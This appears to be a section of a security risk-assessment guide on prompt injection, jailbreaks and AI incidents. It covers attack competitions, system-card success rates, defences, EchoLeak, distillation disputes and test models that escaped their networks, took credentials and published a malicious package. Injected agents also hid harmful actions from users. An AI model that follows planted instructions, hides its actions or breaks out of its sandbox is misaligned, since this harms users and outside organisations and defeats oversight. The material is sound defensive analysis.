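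David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into using its powers for them. Engineers can usually correct this flaw in ordinary programs, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to treat injection as a risk that will remain after they have taken precautions.

### The attacker and the victim

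In a jailbreak, the user tries to defeat the provider's rules, whereas in an indirect injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the assistant reads to make it act against its user. Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in 2023. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Greshake and colleagues and Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect injection, and note that researchers have since confirmed indirect injection many times in commercial products.

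To resist prompt injection, a model has to follow its user's instructions and ignore instructions from other sources, whereas to resist jailbreaking it has to refuse its user. Good results on one are therefore weak evidence about the other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every reported injection test. However, in tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

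Jailbreaks often work by trial and error. A model's refusals are learned tendencies, so a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. Ahmed and colleagues extracted book passages from two commercial models this way.

Successful jailbreaks are also harder to identify than successful injections. A program can check whether an agent sent the forbidden e-mail in an injection test, but somebody has to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous in a jailbreak test. SecurityWeek describes a dispute over a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A stricter judge would count fewer successes from the same answers, so a jailbreak rate means little unless the tester explains how they judged them.

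### Two public competitions

The largest experiments are competitions in which members of the public attack models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour, and indirect injection worked more often than direct attacks. When the organisers retried a selection of the attacks, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours with a single query, and for close to 100% with ten queries in most models.

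Dziemian and colleagues held a competition limited to indirect injection, with a stricter definition of success. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents with tools such as a mailbox or a shop's order system, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in the final answer to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

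Attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13 of them. Tool-using agents, which are the most similar to the mailbox assistant, were the most vulnerable at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

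The requirement of concealment makes the low count of injections in OWASP's incident data less reassuring. If attackers can make an agent hide what it has done, victims may well never find out. This does not prove that many such incidents occur.

The conditions of the competition favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to trigger. An attacker who e-mails a real company has to guess what tools its assistant has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker sends one text and cannot react to the agent's response. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reasoning seemed to help in the one comparison available, where a set of known attacks against the Chinese model Kimi K2 succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

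The organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A company that tests its assistant with easy attacks may therefore learn very little about how well it would withstand better ones.

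### Results in system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it has undergone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives unusually detailed results on prompt injection from two tests by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2026 competition.

One test reuses 1,804 attacks from competitions, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios that mix coding, tools and computer use. In the other test, an automated attacker called Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. All the models had general filters against misuse. Some of the coding runs also used injection probes, which inspect whatever a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

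| Test | Model | Injection probes | Success per attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks | Fable 5.1 | No | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts |
| Competition attacks | Opus 5 | No | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 attempts |
| Shade, coding | Fable 5.1 | No | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios after 200 attempts each |
| Shade, coding | Fable 5.1 | Yes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios |
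| Shade, coding | Opus 5 | No | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade, coding | Opus 5 | Yes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 scenarios |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best against the competition attacks, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Google's models improved between generations. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated the attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

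OpenAI reports separate figures for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect attacks, which arrive in material that a tool supplies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's own attacking model and 3.77% of indirect attacks. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* in October 2026. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect attacks, so 0.01% and 2.87% succeeded.

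The company with the mailbox would be making a mistake if it relied on the lower figure and had its software present each e-mail to the model as a user message. A model is supposed to do what its user asks, within limits, so this would give more authority over the assistant to every stranger who sends an e-mail.

Later models do not always resist these attacks better than earlier ones. The blogger Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found these models, released in November 2026, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for disclosing Mythos 5's weaker protection against prompt injection under a reassuring headline. Assessors should therefore read the tables in a system card as well as its summary, and check them again whenever the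 provider changes the model.

### What repeated attempts add up to

An attack success rate usually refers to a single attempt, but an attacker can try many times, for example by sending more e-mails, which costs almost nothing. As with the extraction of memorised text, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 2%, this chance is 18% in 10 attempts, 50% in about 35, and 87% in 100. At the 2.87% that Cross reports for GPT-6 Sol, it would be 95% in 100 attempts.

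Attack attempts are rarely independent, and a published success rate is usually an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose that attacks succeed 4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 2%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the figure would be 87%.

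Real results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. In Shade's tests of Fable 5.1 without probes, a success rate of 9.26% per attempt should have led to a successful attack in practically every scenario within 200 attempts, but the attacks failed in nine of the 40 scenarios.

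The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who sees the assistant's replies may learn from them and make better attempts later. If the chance of success were 2% for each of the first 50 attempts and 4% for each of the next 50, the probability of at least one success would be 95%, compared with 87% if the chance stayed at 2%. Attackers who adapt to a defence have often defeated defences that withstood every attack in earlier tests.

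Anthropic points out that an attacker targeting many organisations can send the same e-mail to a thousand mailboxes. If the assistants reading those mailboxes all use the same model with similar instructions, either most of them will tend to follow the planted instruction or hardly any will. A provider with thousands of business customers therefore has to plan for an attack that succeeds against most of them, as well as for the average outcome.

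The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in Anthropic's own software, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a good result, but it does not exclude a true success rate of around 2%, even if the scenarios are typical of what attackers will try. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty.

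### Why rates from different tests rarely compare

Two testers can calculate very different success rates from the same events. Dziemian and colleagues divided the number of successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Dividing by only the 67,634 submissions would have given an overall rate of 12.8% instead of 3.2%. Rates per attempt and rates per scenario differ even more, as the table for Fable 5.1 shows.

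The result also depends on which attacks are used. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all attempts in the competition succeeded, but the rate was 2.5% for attacks that had already worked on some model. Against Qwen3 VL, 53% of these selected attacks succeeded.

A benchmark may change while keeping its name. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Opus 5 system card, which reports a 2.0% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. Less than two months later, the Fable 5.1 card reported 4.8% for the same model on the same benchmark. Gray Swan had added new attacks in the meantime, and Anthropic reported results for nine more scenarios. Readers who compared the two cards without reading the notes would conclude that Opus 5 had become less secure.

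Attack success can depend more on the setting than on the model. All 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, according to VentureBeat, but when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Fable 5.1 resisted the competition attacks better than Opus 5, but Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5.

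An assessor can safely compare results from the same test for two models, or for one model with and without a safeguard. The assessor cannot copy any of these published rates into the example company's register as the likelihood that somebody will hijack its assistant, because no one has tested that assistant with its tools and mail. The rates still give ample reason to list the risk.

### Defences that make attacks less likely to succeed

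Developers train models to prioritize genuine instructions over text in the data that merely looks like instructions. According to the card that Schneier quotes, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 in the same test, although training against injection was probably not the only difference between the two models. Greater general ability does not seem to be enough to make models resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance to injection, and it could have been due to chance.

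The drawback of training is easier to see with misuse than with injection, because a model that refuses more malicious requests may also refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests and 61 acceptable ones about computer security, ten times each. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the acceptable ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%.

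Filters check text entering or leaving the model. Anthropic's injection probes reduced Shade's success rate per attempt by 78% for Fable 5.1 and by 85% for Opus 5. For the older Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the rate from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. But filters help less against a persistent attacker. The number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

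David C advises against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A filter can also examine the agent's actions. In Anthropic's coding product, one program inspects incoming text and another blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed a fifth of attacks independently, 4% would get through. The true figure is likely to be higher, because text that gets past the first program may also have been written to lead the model into an action that looks harmless to the second.

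The main drawback of filters is that they block legitimate work. When a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 what protein is, the filter against biological misuse passed the question to a less capable model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. If they are, many of the earlier blocks gave no protection. These filters target misuse by the user, and a filter against prompt injection would make different mistakes. It might, for example, block a customer's e-mail that lists ordinary requests.

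Another defence is to mark untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft found that several ways of doing this made injection harder, according to David C. Even simple tags around outside material can help. Marking takes little effort, and the company should do it. But the marks are only text, so they don't work unless the model follows them.

An organisation can also require human confirmation before the agent does anything important. Zvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that this OpenAI model passed 94% of general tests of whether it asks for confirmation, and almost 100% of those for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. At that 94% rate, an agent would fail to ask before about 60 of every 1,000 actions that require confirmation. A successful injection might also stop the model from asking, so it is safer for the mail tool to hold every message until somebody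 approves it.

If the company receives 20,000 e-mails a day and staff take 30 seconds to check each reply, confirming them all would take 167 hours a day, the work of more than 20 full-time employees. Staff would also tend to approve replies without reading them. The company could require approval only for replies that promise money or contain personal data, but a program would then have to recognise those replies reliably.

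### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Attacks can still succeed against all these defences, so David C recommends concentrating on safeguards that limit what the system can do and do not depend on a language model. The designer should assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use. The worst outcome of an injection is then the most harm a stranger could do with direct access to those tools. Following an online discussion between two developers, David C therefore proposes that a model processing material from someone should have no more privileges than that person.

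Anyone can e-mail the mailbox company, so the assistant should not be able to look up arbitrary customers while it is reading an e-mail. The lookup tool could return only the record for the sender's address, and the mail tool could reply only to the address on file. An attacker whose injection succeeds would then get only their own record. An attacker who forges a customer's address would get nothing, because the reply would go to the real customer.

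Suppose an attacker sends 100 hostile e-mails, each with an independent 2% chance of success, and a success gives access to 1,000 customers' records. A filter that lowers the chance to 0.5% reduces the probability of at least one success from 87% to 39%, but a success still gives access to 1,000 customers' records. With the restricted tools, the probability remains 87%, but a success gives access to no other customer's records. The company can also check the restriction in the tools' code, whereas it can only estimate how well a filter works.

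The restriction has to be in that code, because an attacker could try to override a system prompt instruction that tells the model to look up only the sender's record.

Limiting permissions makes the assistant less useful. For example, it could no longer help a woman who writes from her own address about the heater her mother bought, so a member of staff would have to. Before deciding, the company can measure how often such cases occur by counting last month's e-mails from addresses that didn't match the order they concerned.

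An assistant can cause some harm without special permissions. An injected instruction could still make it promise a refund or insult a customer, although the payment system can block refunds above a fixed amount. Tool restrictions also do little against a jailbreak that produces harmful text, such as a fraudulent letter. For these risks, the company has to rely on training, filters and people who read the replies.

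A company can also look for attacks in progress. An attacker usually has to refine an attack over several attempts, and David C suggests that failed tool calls may reveal these attempts. To detect them, the company needs detailed logs, perhaps with the full text of every input and output, which would also give an intruder more data to steal.

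## Incidents in deployed systems

A company can use its logs to find attacks on its own assistant. To learn about incidents in other people's systems, it has to rely on public records, which editors and researchers compile from press reports, vendors' announcements and government statements. Unlike laboratory experiments, these records concern systems in real use, but nobody knows how many incidents are missing from them.

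### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects alleged cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Many entries have labels based on the MIT AI Risk Repository's seven domains. In late July 2026, the database listed 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 261 under system failures, 219 under discrimination and toxicity, 109 under misinformation and 76 under privacy and security. Privacy and security made up about 8% of the 988 labelled incidents.

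Incident numbers had reached 1618 by then, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), so about two fifths of the incidents already had no label. The database is also growing faster. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

The MIT AI Risk Repository now labels every incident in the database on its own website. In November 2026, malicious actors were still the largest category and system failures the second largest. About half the incidents were intentional, up from 42% under the older labels. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share of fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Very few of the malicious incidents are cyberattacks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Most of the database is therefore irrelevant to an assessor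 looking for cases that resemble the mailbox assistant.

A language model assigns these labels. The repository's team says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but that some errors remain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a small test of a similar method on injuries involving autonomous vehicles and incidents with chatbots. It measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa between model and human was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between two humans. These results are encouraging, but the test compared no more than six pairs of people per topic, and neither topic was about leaks or attacks.

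The choice of what to collect probably distorts the counts more than labelling errors do. Atherton, who edits the roundups, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. Reports of fake election videos there had prompted a search of older local coverage. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. If an editor spent a summer looking for data leaks through chatbots, the security count would rise too.

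Totals differ even more between collectors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news articles. It counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer in all of 2025. By mid-September 2026, the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards.

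### Why security incidents are scarce in the records

Security looks much more important in policy documents than in incident records. Attacks on AI systems are among the risks that MIT's researchers found most often in those documents. Officials may be worrying about something that seldom happens, but the records would contain few security incidents even if such incidents were common.

One reason is secrecy. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice can tell a newspaper, but a company that leaks customer records has an incentive to tell only the people the law requires it to tell. The company may also not know about the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that after Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, two of the organisations it contacted had not noticed. *Open Problems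 in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Many security problems also go into other databases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) shows that only 342 (5%) of the incident records that OWASP's project sorted came from AIAAIC, a collection of AI harms written up much like news stories. The rest came from vulnerability databases, which people who study AI incidents may never consult.

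A vulnerability that the vendor fixes before anyone exploits it may not count as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers harm that has happened but not near misses. California's law on frontier models counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but no widely adopted system collects them systematically for AI, as other high-risk industries do for theirs.

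Finally, classifying an incident under a single domain can hide its security failure. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used a jailbroken version of Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack*). Someone who had to choose one domain for this incident would probably choose malicious actors, so the security count would omit the failure of Claude's safeguards, which the attack depended on.

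Nobody has measured how much each of these effects contributes, so assessors cannot use the figure of 76 to estimate how common security incidents are. Individual cases are more useful for identifying risks, if assessors note how strong the evidence is for each. In some cases, the affected party confirms a loss. In others, researchers have demonstrated a vulnerability without any known victim, or one party accuses another that denies wrongdoing.

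### Confidential material in a public chatbot

In 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential company information into ChatGPT. No attacker was involved, but the information was now also on OpenAI's computers, where Samsung could no longer control who had access to it. The pasting alone does not prove that an outsider read the information or that a model memorised it.

An assessor at Samsung should have listed staff use of public chatbots as a risk, one that exists even in a company with no AI system of its own. The mailbox company may increase this risk by restricting its assistant. If staff have to answer the difficult e-mails themselves, some will probably paste them into whatever chatbot they use at home.

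Atherton lists a similar allegation from May 2026, that quality assurance engineers at the firm COEMPT used Google's Gemini to process Indian students' data. It appears in the roundup's group on public-sector power and civil rights, where someone searching for data leaks would be unlikely to look.

### EchoLeak and later cases of prompt abuse

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's e-mails, documents and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send the user an e-mail containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might then collect sensitive material and expose it to the outsider, even if the user never clicked on anything. This attack, a form of indirect prompt injection, could have exposed anything Copilot was able to read on the user's behalf.

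Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim found the flaw, EchoLeak, in January after studying the product for about three months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and took five months in all to fix the flaw. Microsoft says no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is a demonstrated vulnerability with no known victim. Outsiders cannot easily check Microsoft's statement, and Aim says the attack also hid where the instructions came from. Aim's warnings also call for some caution because the company sells protection for AI agents.

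Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. That score measures severity, so an assessor should not copy it into the likelihood column of a risk register.

An assessor could have listed this risk without foreseeing the details. Researchers had reported a similar flaw in the same product in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July (*Trust No AI* (2024)). That flaw leaked data only if the user clicked a link. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had seen such attacks in a dozen products and describes three conditions that together make them possible: the system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can supply, and it can send data out. The mailbox assistant meets all three, because it can access a customer database, reads e-mails from strangers and has a mail tool. The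 register should name the combination, because each tool may look harmless on its own.

More recent reports describe actual harm, not just vulnerabilities. In one incident on Atherton's list for 2026, an X user reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. In another, an AI support bot at Meta reportedly let strangers take over well-known people's Instagram accounts.

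The support bot case is the closest to the example company. A rule that the assistant may reply only to the address on file protects customers as long as a stranger cannot change that address. If the company later gave the assistant a tool for updating contact details, an attacker might get it to replace a customer's address and then ask for the customer's record. The assessor should list that risk before the company adds the tool.

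### The dispute over distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It says they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other firms had observed on their own platforms. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

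On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency supported these accusations in a joint advisory and also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes them as calling the campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to the Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

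China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and says US companies extensively distil Chinese models. It also calls the geographical restrictions in American user agreements unfair.

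Much of this disagreement is about permission. Some distillation is well documented, because Chinese researchers have openly described training models on the output of American ones. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, gives several examples from a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing ones.

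Anthropic's description of the fraudulent accounts is detailed, and Anthropic has the logs, but outsiders cannot check its attribution from the summary it published. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and it uses the same statement to argue for export controls on chips. For now, an assessor should record Anthropic's claim about the accounts as a credible accusation.

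How much the copying helped is even less certain. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges does not show how much a developer gained. DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported, but the *s1* experiment showed that a small set of examples can improve a model a great deal.

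Incident counts can obscure the difference between accusations and confirmed losses. The OECD's monitor lists the advisory as an event, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) first reports an accusation, then calls the activity "industrial-scale theft". Anyone who counts the monitor's entries will include this one with confirmed losses.

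An assessor at a model provider can list the risk of model copying before the dispute ends. The exposed asset is the model's capabilities, the cause is a customer who spreads queries over many accounts, and the consequence is a cheaper competitor, possibly without the original's safeguards. Anthropic says one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying queries with ordinary customers' requests, so a limit on each account would not be enough.

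A less obvious risk for the mailbox company is that its provider could mistake its heavy use for distillation and reduce the quality of the replies without telling it. The three agencies advise providers to look for unusually heavy use and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their answers subtly so that they are less useful as training data (ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*). Anthropic considers it a warning sign when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company's assistant sends the same system prompt with 20,000 e-mails a day, but presumably from one account, which should make a mistake unlikely. The company can ask its provider about this possible side effect of the defence.

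### Entry through a supplier's software

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's business systems as part of a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws. Cathedral's staff tried for several days without success, but their AI agents then took less than 12 hours to get in through software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

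Anthropic confirmed the entry but said it was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems. These held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach the model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

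The two companies disagree about how significant the entry was and about Cathedral's conduct. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the *Washington Post*'s report, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both companies had something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic was about to go public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

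Both sides accept that unauthorised people could read real data and that the weakness was in a supplier's product, which is enough for an entry in a risk register. There is no sign that anyone else used the weakness, so the proven harm is small. An assessor at Anthropic should have listed every outside application with access to internal systems. Someone who looked only for attacks on models would have missed this path, because it required no prompt injection or other attack on Claude. The mailbox company should record that its provider's sales system may hold its staff's names and addresses, which a criminal could use to write convincing e-mails in the provider's name.

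### Intrusions by models under test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how the models got out of the test network and onto the internet while trying to complete their task. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, and no person directed the individual steps. The models obtained login credentials and opened five datasets that were apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they tampered with anything it distributes to the public.

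OpenAI attributed the breach at Hugging Face to extreme pursuit of a narrow goal, but it was still a real break-in. An assessor at Hugging Face should have listed stolen credentials as a risk. OpenAI's assessment would have needed to include the possibility that a model under test might harm outsiders if its network was not properly closed.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which models had compromised real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a partner. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

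### How often anyone uses a path

A case is enough reason to list a risk because it shows that a cause can lead to a loss. Working out how often this happens also requires knowing how many times nothing went wrong. For EchoLeak, an outsider would need to know how many e-mails Copilot read while it was vulnerable and how many of them were attacks.

Anthropic's review is unusual in giving both numbers. Six runs out of 141,006 is a rate of about one in 23,500. But the total may include many runs that had no route to the internet, and the rate among those that did could be far higher. The rate also comes from tests in which models had instructions to attack something, so it can't be used to predict how an assistant that answers customers' emails will behave.

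*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes another study, which examined 98,380 publicly available add-ons for AI agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. The researchers attributed 54.1% of these to a single actor, so the rate could change quickly if that actor stopped or became more active. All 157 are no longer in the registries. Even if the rate stayed the same, the mailbox company could not use it as the probability that its next add-on will be malicious. The company would probably choose a product from a well-known brand, which is usually safer, but the most active attacker specialised in imitating brands.

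## Surveys of practitioners and trials of threat-modelling methods

Public incident records contain only what somebody discovered and reported. Researchers can also ask the people who build and protect AI systems what access they give outsiders, what worries them and what precautions they take. The answers help assessors judge whether the conditions for an attack are realistic and help them notice concerns that a register has overlooked. But respondents can describe only what they have noticed or believe, so these surveys do not show how often attacks happen.

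### Access in research papers and in companies

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the access that academic attacks require with the access that organisations give. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked directly on AI models or their data filled in all or part of an anonymous questionnaire. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could both query their model and see its outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access the training data, and 7.7% said the model was public.

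Researchers often assume that attackers have more access than practitioners report. In 13 of 16 papers on data poisoning, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Most took none, a small share or a much larger one. Of 40 papers on copying models, 25 used between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries and about 16% allowed any number.

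Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice. For model copying, the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attacker who may send unlimited queries may also send 1,000. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the systems, which is the total for respondents who set higher limits or none (7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6%).

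The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It covered AI in general and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so staff at the company with the mailbox might not have qualified. Respondents could report only the kinds of access they knew about. The survey's questions are still useful to an assessor, however. Anyone can e-mail the company's assistant and read the reply, which puts the company in the survey's largest group. Greater knowledge of AI security was not associated with giving outsiders less access, so the company should not assume that its provider's experts have already dealt with the access outsiders have.

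### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a much larger survey of senior people. It ran between August and October 2025 and had 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. Data leaks were the leading concern about generative AI, at 34%, up from 22% a year earlier. Attackers' growing capabilities came second, at 29%, down from 47%. AISI's tests showed that models' hacking abilities were growing quickly, so this fall does not mean that attackers had become less dangerous.

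The World Economic Forum described another figure from the same survey in three different ways. As printed, the question was what respondents thought had happened to various cyber risks over the past year, and 87% thought that AI-related vulnerabilities had increased. According to the report's text, 87% identified these vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing risk. According to the press release, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026), 87% "experienced" rising vulnerabilities. An assessor who copied the press release's wording into a risk register would record what respondents thought as something that had happened to them.

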